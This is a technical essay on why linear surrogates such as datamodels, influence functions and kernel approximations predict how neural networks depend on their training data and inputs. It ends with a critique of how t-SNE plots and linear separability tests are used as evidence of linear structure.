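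Ilyas and colleagues analyze datamodels by letting each training example i have its own probability xᵢ of being included. The average output is then a smooth function of these probabilities, and its slope in the direction of xᵢ is the average output with example i minus the average output without it. When every xᵢ equals α, this slope is almost exactly the datamodel weight, with a small difference because they use subsets of a fixed size and noisy outputs. So a datamodel is a local linear approximation of the average output around the point where every xᵢ equals α. Averaging the slopes evenly over all values of α gives the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit in game theory.

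For simple interactions we can work out the weights exactly. If two facts are useful only together, each has a weight of α, the probability that the other is present. If any one of k interchangeable images is enough, each has a weight of (1 − α)^(k−1), the probability that all the others are absent:

| Target function | Weight at α = 0.1 | Weight at α = 0.5 | Weight at α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
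| two facts useful only together | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| either of two images is enough | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| any of ten images is enough | 0.39 | 0.002 | 0.000004 |

In the last row, a datamodel fitted to random halves would give the ten images weights near zero, although removing all of them would lower the output from 1 to 0. Almost every random half contains at least one of the ten, so the output hardly varies. At α = 0.1, about a third of the subsets contain none of them, so the datamodel gives the images large weights.

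The real datamodels show a similar pattern. For one CIFAR-10 test image, the α = 0.1 datamodel gave its largest weights to a set of near-duplicates that the α = 0.5 datamodel missed. For other images, the reverse happened. Ilyas and colleagues propose that small fractions reveal the influence of large groups, while large fractions better isolate a few images on which an unusual prediction depends.

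They tested this idea in a simulation by training an ordinary linear regression on 125 data points with 150 yes-or-no features, each present in 10% to 50% of the points. They fitted datamodels using subsets of many different sizes, with a million subsets at each size to make sampling error negligible. They then compared the predicted and actual effects of removing every point with a given feature. Datamodels fitted on large subsets were best at predicting the effect of removing the points with a rare feature, and those fitted on small subsets were best for common features. So even when a model is linear in its input, one set of weights doesn't capture how it depends on the training set.

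The accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks also suggests that the weights must change. Training on 20% of the data instead of 10% raised accuracy from 71.6% to 81.6%. Going from 50% to 75% added two and a half times as many images but raised accuracy by only 2.2 percentage points. This is only indirect evidence about the margin, because accuracy saturates in a way that the margin doesn't.

*Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning* (2024) models this decline by writing an example's average effect on the loss as c/k^b, where k is the size of the training set and c and b depend on the example. Because b can vary, an example that matters more than another in a small training set may matter less in a large one. If b were the same for every example, a larger training set would shrink all the weights by the same factor and leave their order unchanged.

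The Fourier analysis doesn't rule out large changes in the weights. Saunshi and colleagues acknowledge that an arbitrary function could behave very differently at p = 0.5 and p = 0.6. With 50,000 examples, random subsets drawn at these two values almost never have the same size, so a perfect fit at one implies nothing about the other. They expect real networks to change little when the training set grows by 20%, but leave showing this to future work.

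### Removals far outside the sampled range

The removal experiments are the main evidence that the narrow range of subsets doesn't fully explain the fit. A random half of CIFAR-10 contains about 640 of the 1,280 images with the largest weights for a target, with a standard deviation of about 18. The full training set contains all 1,280, and after the largest removals it contains none. These counts are about 36 standard deviations above and below the average in the subsets used to fit the datamodel. A function that is linear only near that average could be far from the linear prediction at that distance, yet the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.96.

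Ilyas and colleagues also measured the effect of removing the chosen group and then training on a random half of the remaining data. The same datamodels predicted these effects too. The weights are therefore informative both for subsets similar to those used to fit them and for subsets very different from those.

But curvature can make the predicted changes the wrong size without lowering the correlation much. In the e^s example, removing ten parts from the full mask lowers the output by about 2,100, but the linear surrogate predicts a drop of 15, less than a hundredth of that. The correlation between predicted and actual drops is still above 0.99 across removals of up to 50 parts, because the predicted drops are roughly proportional to the actual ones.

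Real margins are unlikely to bend that much, and the sum of the largest datamodel weights gave a useful estimate of how many images had to be removed to flip a prediction. A function that bends gently, with most weights growing or shrinking together as the training set grows, would be consistent with both the successful removals and the differences between fractions. One could measure the bending by regressing the actual changes on the predicted ones, separately for each target. A slope near 1 would mean that weights estimated from random halves of the training set are still the right size near the full set.

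## Could the target itself be close to linear or bilinear?

The suggestion that linear surrogates predict training outcomes well because the target function has few interactions does not yet explain their success, since "close to linear" and "has a high R²" mean the same thing. *Faithful to What?* (2025) makes this equivalence explicit for networks as functions of their inputs. It defines a network's linearity score as the R² of the best linear surrogate, which is the share of the network's output variance that the surrogate captures. It also notes that a network can learn a nearly linear function from highly nonlinear data, or the reverse, so we can't infer the score from the task.

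The hypothesis becomes useful if we have a reason to expect linearity, or if we can derive a prediction from it that a good fit alone doesn't imply. A simplified theory of training provides a possible reason, and assuming a bilinear target leads to such a prediction.

### Linear once one input is fixed

Let s(a, b) = ab, where a and b are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. This is the parity of two parts, so a linear surrogate that takes both as inputs has an R² of 0. But if we fix b at either value, s is just a or −a, so a linear surrogate in a alone has an R² of 1.

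A datamodel also fixes one of two inputs. The output of training depends on the target image x and on the mask m, and each datamodel holds x constant. Suppose that

output(x, m) = φ(x) · (m₁ψ(z₁) + … + mₙψ(zₙ)),

where φ turns the target image into a list of k numbers, ψ does the same for each training example zᵢ, and the dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. For a fixed x, example i always contributes φ(x)·ψ(zᵢ), so the datamodel is exactly linear.

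However, unless k is small, the formula only restates linearity for all targets at once. Any collection of exactly linear datamodels fits it with k = n. We can let φ(x) be the list of datamodel weights for x, and ψ(zᵢ) be a list of zeros with a single 1 in position i.

A small k does lead to a new prediction about the table of datamodel weights, which has one row per target and one column per training example. Under the hypothesis, every row is a linear combination of the same k rows, so the table's rank is at most k. The limit is looser for a classifier's margin, since each class may have its own ψ. With ten classes, the rank can be as high as 10k.

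The exact version of the hypothesis also implies that the weights don't depend on the subsampling fraction, but the CIFAR-10 weights clearly do. So the target is at best approximately bilinear, and the question is whether the table has approximately low rank.

### The rank of the table of weights

Ilyas and colleagues ran nearly the analysis needed here, but for a different purpose. They took the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images as targets, rescaled each row of weights to length one, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation among the rows. The top 500 directions accounted for only 50% of that variation, but ten directions accounted for 90% of the variation in a trained network's penultimate-layer features, the numbers from which the last layer computes the logits.

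If those features were φ, we would expect the table to have a much lower effective rank than this. But the measured rank could be much higher than the true one.

One reason is estimation noise. Independent errors in the weights spread over all 50,000 directions, and in a table of pure noise the top 500 would account for only about 4% of the variation. So if slightly more than half of the variation were noise, the top 500 directions would account for the observed 50% even in a table with a true rank below 500.

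That much noise is plausible for weights fitted without a penalty. With 100,000 networks, predictions from weights computed as differences of averages had a rank correlation of 0.213 with the margins of new networks. If those networks were also trained on random halves, this implies that the choice of subset accounts for roughly a sixth of the variance in a single network's margin. With 300,000 networks, about half of the variation in unpenalised weights would then be noise. LASSO removes much of this noise, so noise probably isn't the full explanation.

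However, LASSO can itself raise the rank. If the images lie evenly around a circle, and the weight of one image for another is the cosine of the angle between them, the table of weights has rank 2. A LASSO penalty of 0.9 would reduce the size of every weight by 0.9 and set those smaller than 0.9 to zero. About 29% of the weights would survive. The top two directions would then account for only 46% of the variation instead of all of it, because each row would have become a pair of narrow bumps, which two directions can't reproduce at every position.

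Datamodels predict an average over training runs. Even if each run is bilinear with its own φ and ψ, the average over many runs could have a very high rank, because the ranks of the different tables can add up.

But many of the directions look real. Ilyas and colleagues report that even the 76th component picks out images that share a visible feature, in both the training and test sets, whereas components of the penultimate-layer features stop doing this after the tenth. When they retrained without the training images most important to a component, accuracy changed in the expected direction on the targets that score highest and lowest on it.

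So a rank of about ten looks unlikely, but we can't tell from the 50% figure whether the rank is a few hundred or several thousand. A better test would fit unpenalised weights twice, on separate pools of networks, and measure only the variation that the two resulting tables of weights share. The errors in the two tables would be independent, so they would largely cancel. This would still test the average over runs rather than any single run.

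### Linear in the parameters

A reason for linearity might come from a standard simplification of training. Let f(x; w) be a network's output on input x when its parameters are w. If training moves the parameters only slightly from their starting values w₀, then

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + g(x)·(w − w₀),

where g(x) is the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each parameter. This approximation is linear in the parameters but not in x. The dot product K(x, z) = g(x)·g(z) is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much a small training step on example z changes the output on x, so we can treat it as a measure of similarity.

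Suppose we train the approximate network by minimising the squared error plus λ times the squared distance of the parameters from w₀. This is kernel ridge regression, and its solution has a closed form. If the initial output is zero, the trained network predicts

f(x) = kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y.

Here k lists the similarities between x and the training examples, K is the table of similarities among the training examples, y lists their labels, and I is the identity matrix. Removing an example deletes its entries from k and y and its row and column from K, so we have to invert a different matrix.

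To see what this does to the mask, scale the kernel so that every example has a similarity of 1 to itself, and let O be K with its diagonal set to zero. If O is small enough (all its eigenvalues below 1 + λ in size), the inverse has the expansion

(K + λI)⁻¹ = I/(1 + λ) − O/(1 + λ)² + O²/(1 + λ)³ − …

and the prediction becomes

f(x; m) = Σᵢ mᵢkᵢyᵢ/(1 + λ) − Σᵢ≠ⱼ mᵢmⱼkᵢKᵢⱼyⱼ/(1 + λ)² + …

The first sum is linear in the mask. Every later term contains a similarity Kᵢⱼ between two different training examples, so the interactions come entirely from training examples that resemble one another. If none do, the target is exactly linear.

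For example, let λ = 0.1, and take two training examples with label 1 and a similarity of 0.7 to the target. Either one alone gives a prediction of 0.7/1.1 = 0.64. Together they give 1.4/(1.1 + c), where c is their similarity to each other:

| Similarity between the two examples | Prediction with both | Interaction | R² of the best linear fit at p = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 1.27 | 0 | 1 |
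| 0.1 | 1.17 | −0.11 | above 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | −0.40 | 0.91 |
| 1 (duplicates) | 0.67 | −0.61 | 0.71 |

The effects of two unrelated examples add exactly. With two duplicates, the second raises the prediction only from 0.64 to 0.67. The model is linear in its parameters in every row, so linearity in the parameters doesn't imply linearity in the mask. Whether a flat boundary can separate the classes in gradient space doesn't matter here either, because that is a property of the features, not of how examples combine.

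Linearised training is, however, exactly linear in the labels. The formula for f(x) multiplies each label by a number that depends on the training inputs but not on any of the labels. If we keep both duplicates and change their labels, the effects of the two changes add up exactly. An experiment could remove groups of training images in some runs, relabel them in others, and check which effects are closer to additive. If training is close to kernel ridge regression, the effects of relabelling should be much closer to additive whenever the groups contain near-duplicates. The networks would need to be trained on squared error, because with the usual cross-entropy loss the prediction is not linear in the labels.

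### When similar examples are numerous

The expansion in O works for two examples but not for a real training set. If 25,000 examples have an average similarity of only 0.01 to each other, O has an eigenvalue of about 250, so the terms of the series grow instead of shrinking. The target can still be close to linear over random subsets, but for a different reason.

We can write the same prediction in terms of the gradients as

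f(x; m) = g(x) · A(m)⁻¹ (m₁y₁g(z₁) + … + mₙyₙg(zₙ)),

where A(m) is λI plus the sum of g(zᵢ)g(zᵢ)ᵀ over the included examples. The bracket is linear in the mask, so only A(m)⁻¹ can cause interactions. When many examples contribute to A(m), its value is nearly the same for every random subset. Let Ā be its average and w̄ the parameter change that we get by putting averages everywhere. To first order in the variation between subsets, the datamodel weight of example i is

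θᵢ(x) = g(x) · Ā⁻¹g(zᵢ) · (yᵢ − g(zᵢ)·w̄).

The last bracket is the average model's error on example i, so an example that the average model already fits gets no weight. The whole expression has the bilinear form φ(x)·ψ(zᵢ). Linearised training therefore leads to an approximately bilinear target if A(m) is stable.

A simple case shows how many examples this takes. 50,000 training examples are split into k equal groups, and the model predicts the average label of the target's group. This is a linearised model with one feature per group and no ridge penalty, and its table of weights has a rank of about k. When the model is trained on random halves of the data, a linear surrogate has an R² of 0.99 with 500 groups of 100, but only about 0.86 with 5,000 groups of ten. The fit is worse with smaller groups because the number of included examples in each group varies more relative to its average.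 In this case, low rank and linearity both hold when each prediction depends on many interchangeable examples, and weaken as that number falls.

Real networks usually have more parameters than training examples, so A(m) could be unstable in most directions. The argument still works if training effectively uses only a moderate number of directions, which a strong ridge penalty or early stopping can ensure. The argument also requires the gradients g to stay the same when the training subset changes, which needs evidence for real networks.

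### Do trained networks behave like kernel methods?

A network trained by gradient descent is exactly equivalent to a kernel method whose kernel is the sum of the tangent kernels from every training step. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) cite this result as well established in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*. But the kernel depends on the path training took, which in turn depends on which examples were present, so the equivalence doesn't limit interactions between training examples at all.

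Engel and colleagues tested a stronger version with a single kernel computed from the finished network's gradients. They summed the gradients' dot products over classes and normalised the result so that every input has a similarity of 1 to itself. Their surrogate, fitted to the network's training data, predicts each class from a weighted sum of an input's similarities to the training examples. They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, to compare the surrogate's probability for the correct class with the network's. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.78 means that the surrogate and the network order 89% of input pairs the same way.

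Across eight combinations of network and dataset, τ ranged from 0.70 to 0.88. It was 0.78 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and about the same for BERT-base on a test of grammatical acceptability. On CIFAR-10 the surrogates' accuracy was within half a percentage point of the networks'. The trained network's gradients are therefore good features for imitating it.

The tangent kernel as the theory defines it, without the normalisation, did noticeably worse in the same comparison. Its τ was 0.66 rather than 0.78 for the ResNet-18, and about 0.5 rather than 0.81 for BERT-base. Engel and colleagues also note that infinitely wide networks, for which the theory is exact, don't adapt their features to the data as ordinary networks do. They compute the kernel after training, so it includes whatever features the network learned from its full training set. A network trained on half the data might learn different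 ones.

Their surrogate is also less like a datamodel than it looks. For each class, it is a constant plus a sum with one term per training example, and Engel and colleagues use the terms to attribute the prediction to the data. But they fitted the coefficients with all the examples present, so removing an example doesn't necessarily subtract its term from the prediction. In the ridge example with two duplicates, each contributes 0.33 to the prediction of 0.67, but when we remove one, the other's contribution rises to 0.64.

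Attribution methods need not linearise everything. Park and colleagues describe two extremes. One is to leave the network's output as it is and rely on a single Newton step to capture all the non-linearity, as influence functions normally do. The other is to treat the loss itself as linear in the parameters, which works badly because the loss is a strongly curved function of the output. They instead linearise an intermediate quantity, chosen because linear datamodels approximate it well. The method's design therefore assumes that linear surrogates succeed, so its results can't independently explain why they do.

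### Derivatives through the whole of training

Influence functions predict the effect of removing a group of training examples by adding up the rates at which the output changes with each example's weight in the loss. This weight is normally 1, and removing the example sets it to 0. When the loss is convex, so that any local minimum is also a global minimum, the rates have a simple formula and the predictions are usually very accurate. For deep networks, predictions from approximate versions of influence functions have correlated only weakly or moderately with the results of retraining.

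Accurate derivatives and a linear target are different properties, as the ridge example shows. If an unrelated example has weight v, it contributes 0.7v/(v + 0.1) to the prediction. This curve is almost flat at v = 1 and drops steeply near v = 0, so the slope at 1 greatly underestimates the effect of removal. The following table compares it with the best linear fit over random masks:

| What we remove | Actual drop | Prediction from derivatives | Prediction from random masks |
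|---|---|---|---|
| one of two unrelated examples | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| both unrelated examples | 1.27 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| one of two duplicates | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| both duplicates | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

When the examples are unrelated, the target is exactly linear over masks, but the derivatives are too small by a factor of 11. This factor is 1/(1 − h), where h is the example's leverage, or how much the model's prediction for an example changes per unit change in that example's own label. Here h is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. In ridge regression, dividing each derivative by 1 − h gives the exact effect of removing any single example, including one of two duplicates, but it doesn't give the correct effect of removing both duplicates.

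*MAGIC* computes the derivatives exactly for deep networks. It fixes the random seed and the order of the data, so that the same weights on the training examples always produce the same network. It then works backward from the final output through every training step, adding up how much each example's weight affected the result at that step. For each test example, this takes three to five times as much computation as training the network.

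When random 1% subsets of the training data were removed, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on instruction data, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

The predicted losses were also about the right size, which correlations alone can't show. In the ridge example, derivatives get the size badly wrong when leverage is high. Their accuracy in *MAGIC* therefore suggests that most training examples in these networks have low leverage, although removing random groups reveals little about a few exceptional ones. In the linearised theory, low leverage also makes A(m) stable, so this partly supports the idea that each example makes a small, nearly additive contribution.

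But *MAGIC* computes its derivatives through the network's real training, without assuming that the output is linear in the parameters, so it can't test whether the tangent-kernel approximation is correct. It shows that a network's output can be close to linear in small changes to the data even when its training is highly nonlinear. Training that is linear in the parameters can still produce large interactions, as it does with the duplicates.

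The evidence also covers a special kind of training, since Ilyas and Engstrom require the training procedure to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivatives only slightly. Doubling a small change in an example's weight should then roughly double the effect of that change. They say many standard training procedures are not smooth, and that no additive method can predict such procedures well. Some need to be modified, and a simple way is to treat the network after a few hundred training steps as the starting point, which leaves out the influence of the data seen before then.

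For CIFAR-10, 1% of the data is 500 images, but the datamodels were tested on subsets that lack 25,000. Any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance, and *MAGIC* already fit worse when 10,000 images were missing. Ilyas and Engstrom describe the method as in some sense optimal among linear predictors. That is plausible near the full training set, but weights fitted by regression to subsets lacking 20% of the data might predict those subsets better. In Shah and colleagues' ResNet-50, weights fitted to random ablations predicted such ablations about twice as well as the effects of single removals did.

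### Bilinear layers are quadratic in their input

Some networks contain layers that researchers call bilinear, which might seem to support the hypothesis directly. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, study layers whose outputs have the form

(w·x)(v·x),

where w and v are lists of learned weights. This is bilinear in w and v, and it would be bilinear in two separate inputs. But both factors receive the same x, so we can't fix one input and vary the other, and the output is quadratic in x. With w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), it is x₁x₂. For inputs of ±1 this is parity, which a linear surrogate can't fit at all. Pearce and colleagues describe a similar behaviour in their trained networks: a component responds strongly when the input matches either of two patterns but not both.

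These layers limit the order of interactions. One layer contains products of at most two inputs, and two stacked layers allow products of up to four. If an output consists only of products mᵢmⱼ with coefficients of random sign, a linear fit to it has about the same R² as a linear fit to m₁m₂ alone, which is at least two thirds when masks keep at least half of the parts. The masks can therefore make a quadratic target look fairly linear even though it contains interactions.

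Pearce and colleagues also found that their layers had low rank. For each output, they put the coefficients of all the products into a symmetric matrix and split it into independent patterns. In a classifier of handwritten digits, only a small fraction of the 512 patterns per digit had much weight, and keeping only a handful reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. Language models with bilinear layers reached the same loss as ones with ordinary layers for the same training time, and a slightly higher loss for the same amount of data. So networks with simple, low-rank interactions can perform well, but this doesn't show that ordinary networks have such interactions, or that the map from training data to outputs has a similarly low rank.

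### Linear representations inside a network

A much larger literature is about a different kind of linearity. When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent features of the input, such as a sentence's sentiment, as directions in the space of activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts 612 papers that use the term, 447 of them from 2025.

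This hypothesis doesn't imply that a linear surrogate will work. Suppose that a language model can answer a question only if it has read both of two sentences, and that its activations are then m₁m₂d for some direction d. The feature "knows the answer" is represented perfectly linearly, and we can read it off by measuring the activations along d. But as a function of the mask, the feature is a pure interaction between the two sentences. The surrogate is exact only if the activations are a sum of separate contributions from the sentences, which a linear representation doesn't require.

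Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak version, that some are. Several counterexamples contradict the strong version. For example, language models represent days of the week as a circle and numbers in addition problems as a spiral. The weak version is almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that anyone claiming linearity should specify the model, layer, feature and data, and state whether a linear map can merely recover the feature or whether the model also uses it.

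How well a linear model can predict a feature can depend on how the feature is defined. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers that labeled pieces as black or white from the activations were right only 62% to 75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when the labels were the current player's pieces and the opponent's instead. A surrogate's fit can likewise depend on whether it predicts a probability or its log-odds.

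Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, give an architectural reason for linear representations. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, compute their output scores by applying a linear map to the final activations, and parts of their attention layers are also linear. Saurez and colleagues prove that any feature recovered through such a map must lie in a subspace that is the same in every context, because the directions the map responds to don't depend on context. But the theorem applies only to features that a linear map can recover, so it can't explain why so many features can be recovered this way.

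Their experiment is more informative. They trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a nonlinear network instead of the usual linear output map. It reached about 95% accuracy on new problems, but a linear classifier trained on the same activations reached only about 20%. With some random seeds, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear classifier succeeded too. A nonlinear output stage therefore allows representations that a linear one couldn't use. One could test surrogates in a similar way by training image classifiers with each kind of output stage and comparing how well linear surrogates predict the effect of ablating filters.

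The architecture can't be the only cause, because the same model represents some facts much more linearly than others. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies relations such as the one between a musician and an instrument. It uses a linear surrogate, a linear map plus a constant, to approximate how the model gets from the activations for "Miles Davis" to those that produce "trumpet". The surrogate is computed from derivatives averaged over eight examples. Earlier work found that such a map works for over 80% of countries and their largest cities but for under 30% of stars and their constellations.

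Merullo and colleagues relate this difference to the training data. They measured how often they could use the linear map to change the model's answer to that of another example. This success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with the logarithm of the number of times the two terms occur together in the training text. It passed 90% at an average of about 1,100 co-occurrences for GPT-J, 2,000 for OLMo-7B and 4,400 for OLMo-1B, regardless of when in training they happened. (Their abstract swaps the first two figures.) The derivatives also underestimated the best slope, so the researchers had to scale up each map, much as one has to correct an influence function for leverage.

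These results suggest that linearity is partly learned and varies with the content, though they don't establish that frequency causes it. We should therefore expect the fit of a linear surrogate to vary too, even between questions to the same model.

### Are networks almost linear inside?

*Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, a forum post by a user called beren, takes the broader view that networks are nearly linear in their internal representations. The post lists circumstantial evidence, for example that averaging the parameters of two models fine-tuned from the same starting point often gives a working model. Its suggested causes include a bias in training toward simple functions, activation functions that are almost linear, and a version of the tangent-kernel theory. It also raises the possibility that human brains can only perceive linear features, in which case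 researchers would miss the nonlinear ones.

One commenter proposes testing the claim by computing f(x + y) − f(x) − f(y) for pairs of inputs, and says the claim doesn't follow from the evidence. The author answers that the map from input to output is clearly nonlinear, and that the claim is about the space of features in between. The claim therefore doesn't explain why surrogates can predict outputs. In other replies, commenters object to the tangent-kernel argument because the kernels of realistic networks keep changing during training, and because a fixed kernel can't account for learned features that transfer to new tasks. The author agrees that the theory is wrong in its specifics but thinks it is useful at a coarse level.

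Another reply is more relevant to surrogates because it is about interactions. Networks seem to represent many more features than they have dimensions, so their directions overlap slightly and every active feature disturbs the others. If the response to a feature were quadratic, the effect of switching it on would depend on which overlapping features were already active. A linear response avoids this, so training might favour additive readouts. The commenter suspects that a proof exists but doesn't have one. The argument would apply to filters and context sentences, where the network is already trained, but it doesn't cover how training examples combine.

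### Evidence whose effects add

A commenter on the post also suggests a reason that has nothing to do with networks. If distant parts of a system are independent given a few underlying variables, then the log-probability of the whole is approximately a sum over the parts. The commenter concedes that the approximation is loose and the mathematics unfinished, but there is a simple exact version for context sentences.

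Consider an ideal reasoner who decides whether an answer is right. By Bayes' rule, each sentence multiplies the odds by the probability of seeing that sentence if the answer is right, divided by its probability if the answer is wrong. If the sentences are independent in both cases, these ratios don't depend on which other sentences are present. Taking logarithms gives

log-odds = prior log-odds + m₁r₁ + … + mₙrₙ,

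where rᵢ is the logarithm of the ratio for sentence i. This is exactly a linear surrogate, and it holds for the output that Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose. A language model that weighs evidence roughly as it should would then have a nearly linear target because of the task, whatever its internal workings.

The formula fails when the sentences aren't independent evidence. A copy of a sentence adds nothing to the original, and two facts that are useful only together each have a ratio near 1 on their own. A test of this explanation would compare documents with independent clues, repeated clues and clues that are useful only together. If the explanation is right, the interactions should be close to zero for the independent clues, negative for the repeated ones and positive for those that must be combined.

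A similar argument applies to training examples only in the very restricted case where a learner chooses between two hypotheses. Each independent example then adds a fixed amount to the log-odds between them. With more hypotheses, the prediction is an average over them, weighted by how well each fits the data, and its log-odds are no longer a sum over examples. A prediction that effectively depends on two competing explanations of an image could still be close to a sum over training examples.

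## Can t-SNE plots or separability tests confirm such an explanation?

Researchers often look for linear structure in a trained network's features, the numbers it computes from an input before its final output. They usually do this by plotting the features in two dimensions, often with t-SNE, or by fitting a linear classifier to them. If a flat boundary in feature space separates the classes, a linear readout (a weighted sum of the features compared with a threshold) can reproduce the network's decisions. This might seem to support the hypothesis that a surrogate's target is close to linear or bilinear.

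### How t-SNE draws a map

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, gives each point of a high-dimensional dataset a place on a flat map. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced it as an easier-to-optimise version of an older method. It works as follows:

1. For each point xᵢ, every other point xⱼ gets a neighbour probability proportional to exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σᵢ²), so closer points get higher probabilities.
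2. The algorithm chooses each width σᵢ so that the perplexity of these probabilities equals a number picked by the user. Perplexity is the exponential of the entropy. A perplexity of 30 means that the probabilities are as spread out as if 30 neighbours were equally likely.
3. It combines the probabilities from i to j and from j to i into one number pᵢⱼ per pair, scaled so that all pairs add up to 1.
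4. It places the points on the plane at positions yᵢ and gives each pair a second number qᵢⱼ, proportional to 1/(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²) and scaled in the same way.
5. It moves the points step by step to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the sum of pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ) over all pairs.

The KL divergence is large when two close neighbours in the data end up far apart on the map. A pair with a tiny pᵢⱼ adds little to the sum wherever its points are placed. The map therefore tends to keep near neighbours together but does not reliably show the distance between separate groups. It also loses most information about how tightly packed each group is, because σᵢ adapts to the local density.

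### Islands from almost equidistant points

*Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) gives some mathematical support for trusting the islands in these plots. It proves that t-SNE can recover well-separated clusters during its early steps, when the algorithm exaggerates the attraction between neighbours. But it does not prove the converse, which anyone reading a plot needs, that islands on the map come from well-separated clusters in the data.

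*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that the converse is false. If we add the same constant C to every squared distance, each term in step 1 is multiplied by exp(−C/2σᵢ²). This factor cancels when we scale the probabilities to add up to 1, so the map doesn't change.

We can add a constant C to every squared distance in any dataset by giving each point its own extra dimension, in which its coordinate is √(C/2) and every other point's is 0. If distances are 1 within clusters and 2 between them, setting C = 1,000 changes them to 31.64 and 31.69. The points are then almost equidistant, but t-SNE draws the same clusters.

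Bergam and colleagues measure separation with the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means minimal separation. They prove that a t-SNE map with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with any score between 0 and 1. They also built an impostor version of a real dataset of 2,638 cells. Its clusters were much less separated, but its map was almost indistinguishable from the original's. When they changed the distances between 200 equidistant points by 1% or less, they got strikingly different maps.

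A separability test would not detect the impostors made with private dimensions. When each point has its own dimension, a linear classifier can set each point's label independently, so the classes are separable under any labeling.

*On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) notes that t-SNE can generate clusters that are not in the data and that the user's settings can strongly affect the plot. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* is an illustrated guide to common misreadings of these plots.

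### Classes that overlap only on the map

The opposite error is also easy to produce. In one example, each point has 100 coordinates of random noise with variance 1, and one more coordinate that is +1 for the first class and −1 for the second. The squared distance between two points from the same class averages 200, with a standard deviation of about 28. For points from different classes, the average is 204. A point's nearest neighbours therefore come from both classes, and a map based on neighbours will mix them, even though the last coordinate alone separates the classes perfectly.

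Bergam and colleagues produced a similar failure with 400 points drawn from two bell-shaped clusters in 2,000 dimensions. t-SNE showed two separate groups until they added one point at the average position of the others, and then the groups disappeared. In so many dimensions, the new point was the nearest neighbour of most of the others, so it took up much of their neighbour probability. The original 400 points had not moved, so any flat boundary that had separated the two clusters still did.

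With real data it took more points. Bergam and colleagues used numerical representations of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 such points could halve the silhouette score of the original articles on the map.

Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, show that part of the problem is the quantity t-SNE minimises. If all points are equidistant, the best map puts them in the same place. They prove that nearly the same happens with random points on a high-dimensional sphere. It still happens after they remove a band around the equator, leaving two caps that a flat boundary can separate. In practice t-SNE usually stops at a local minimum rather than the best map, and their experiments suggest that it may still separate the caps within the tiny area they occupy.

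### Reading separability off a plot

*Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2022) relies on such plots. An image's owner can make it an unlearnable example by adding a perturbation too faint for people to notice before publishing it. A network trained on such images learns the shortcut of recognising the perturbations instead of the contents, and then does badly on clean images. An earlier method, error-minimising noise, reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 93.8% to 14.7%.

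Ren and colleagues argue that the shortcut works better when the perturbations of different classes are linearly separable. They compare methods using t-SNE maps of the perturbations, although they concede that t-SNE "cannot accurately describe the high-dimension space". Their own method and hand-designed synthetic noise produce clean clusters, while error-minimising noise produces clusters with some mixing. They conclude that error-minimising noise is less separable.

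The mixing doesn't establish this, as the example with 100 noisy coordinates shows. The paper also cites earlier work by Da Yu and colleagues, which found that such perturbations are commonly linearly separable. The accuracies don't clearly follow the plots either. In one table, synthetic noise leaves CIFAR-10 accuracy at 19.2%, which is worse protection than error-minimising noise gives. In another, synthetic noise protects better, with accuracy at 14.1% compared with 15.9% for error-minimising noise.

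Their method also optimises a measure of compactness rather than separability. For each pair of classes, it divides the average distances of the perturbations from their class centres by the distance between the two centres. Two long parallel rows of points, one unit apart, would score very badly even though a straight line separates them.

### Fitting a classifier

A better approach is to fit a linear classifier to the full-dimensional features and measure its accuracy on held-out data. Two comparisons help interpret the result. The first is a nonlinear classifier fitted to the same features. If only the nonlinear classifier succeeds, the information is present but not in linear form. If both fail, the information may be absent. The second is a linear classifier fitted to the same points with shuffled labels. If it also separates the training points perfectly, then separating them with the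 real labels means very little.

Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how often a random labeling is separable. Take N points in d dimensions and consider flat boundaries through the origin. (A classifier with a constant term has one extra dimension.) Suppose the points are in general position, meaning that no d of them lie on a common flat surface through the origin. Of the 2ᴺ ways to divide the points into two classes, the number that are linearly separable is

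2 · [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. When N = 2d, the bracket contains exactly the first half of the terms for N − 1. These make up half of their total because the terms are symmetric, so exactly half of all labelings are separable. If N is no larger than d, every labeling is.

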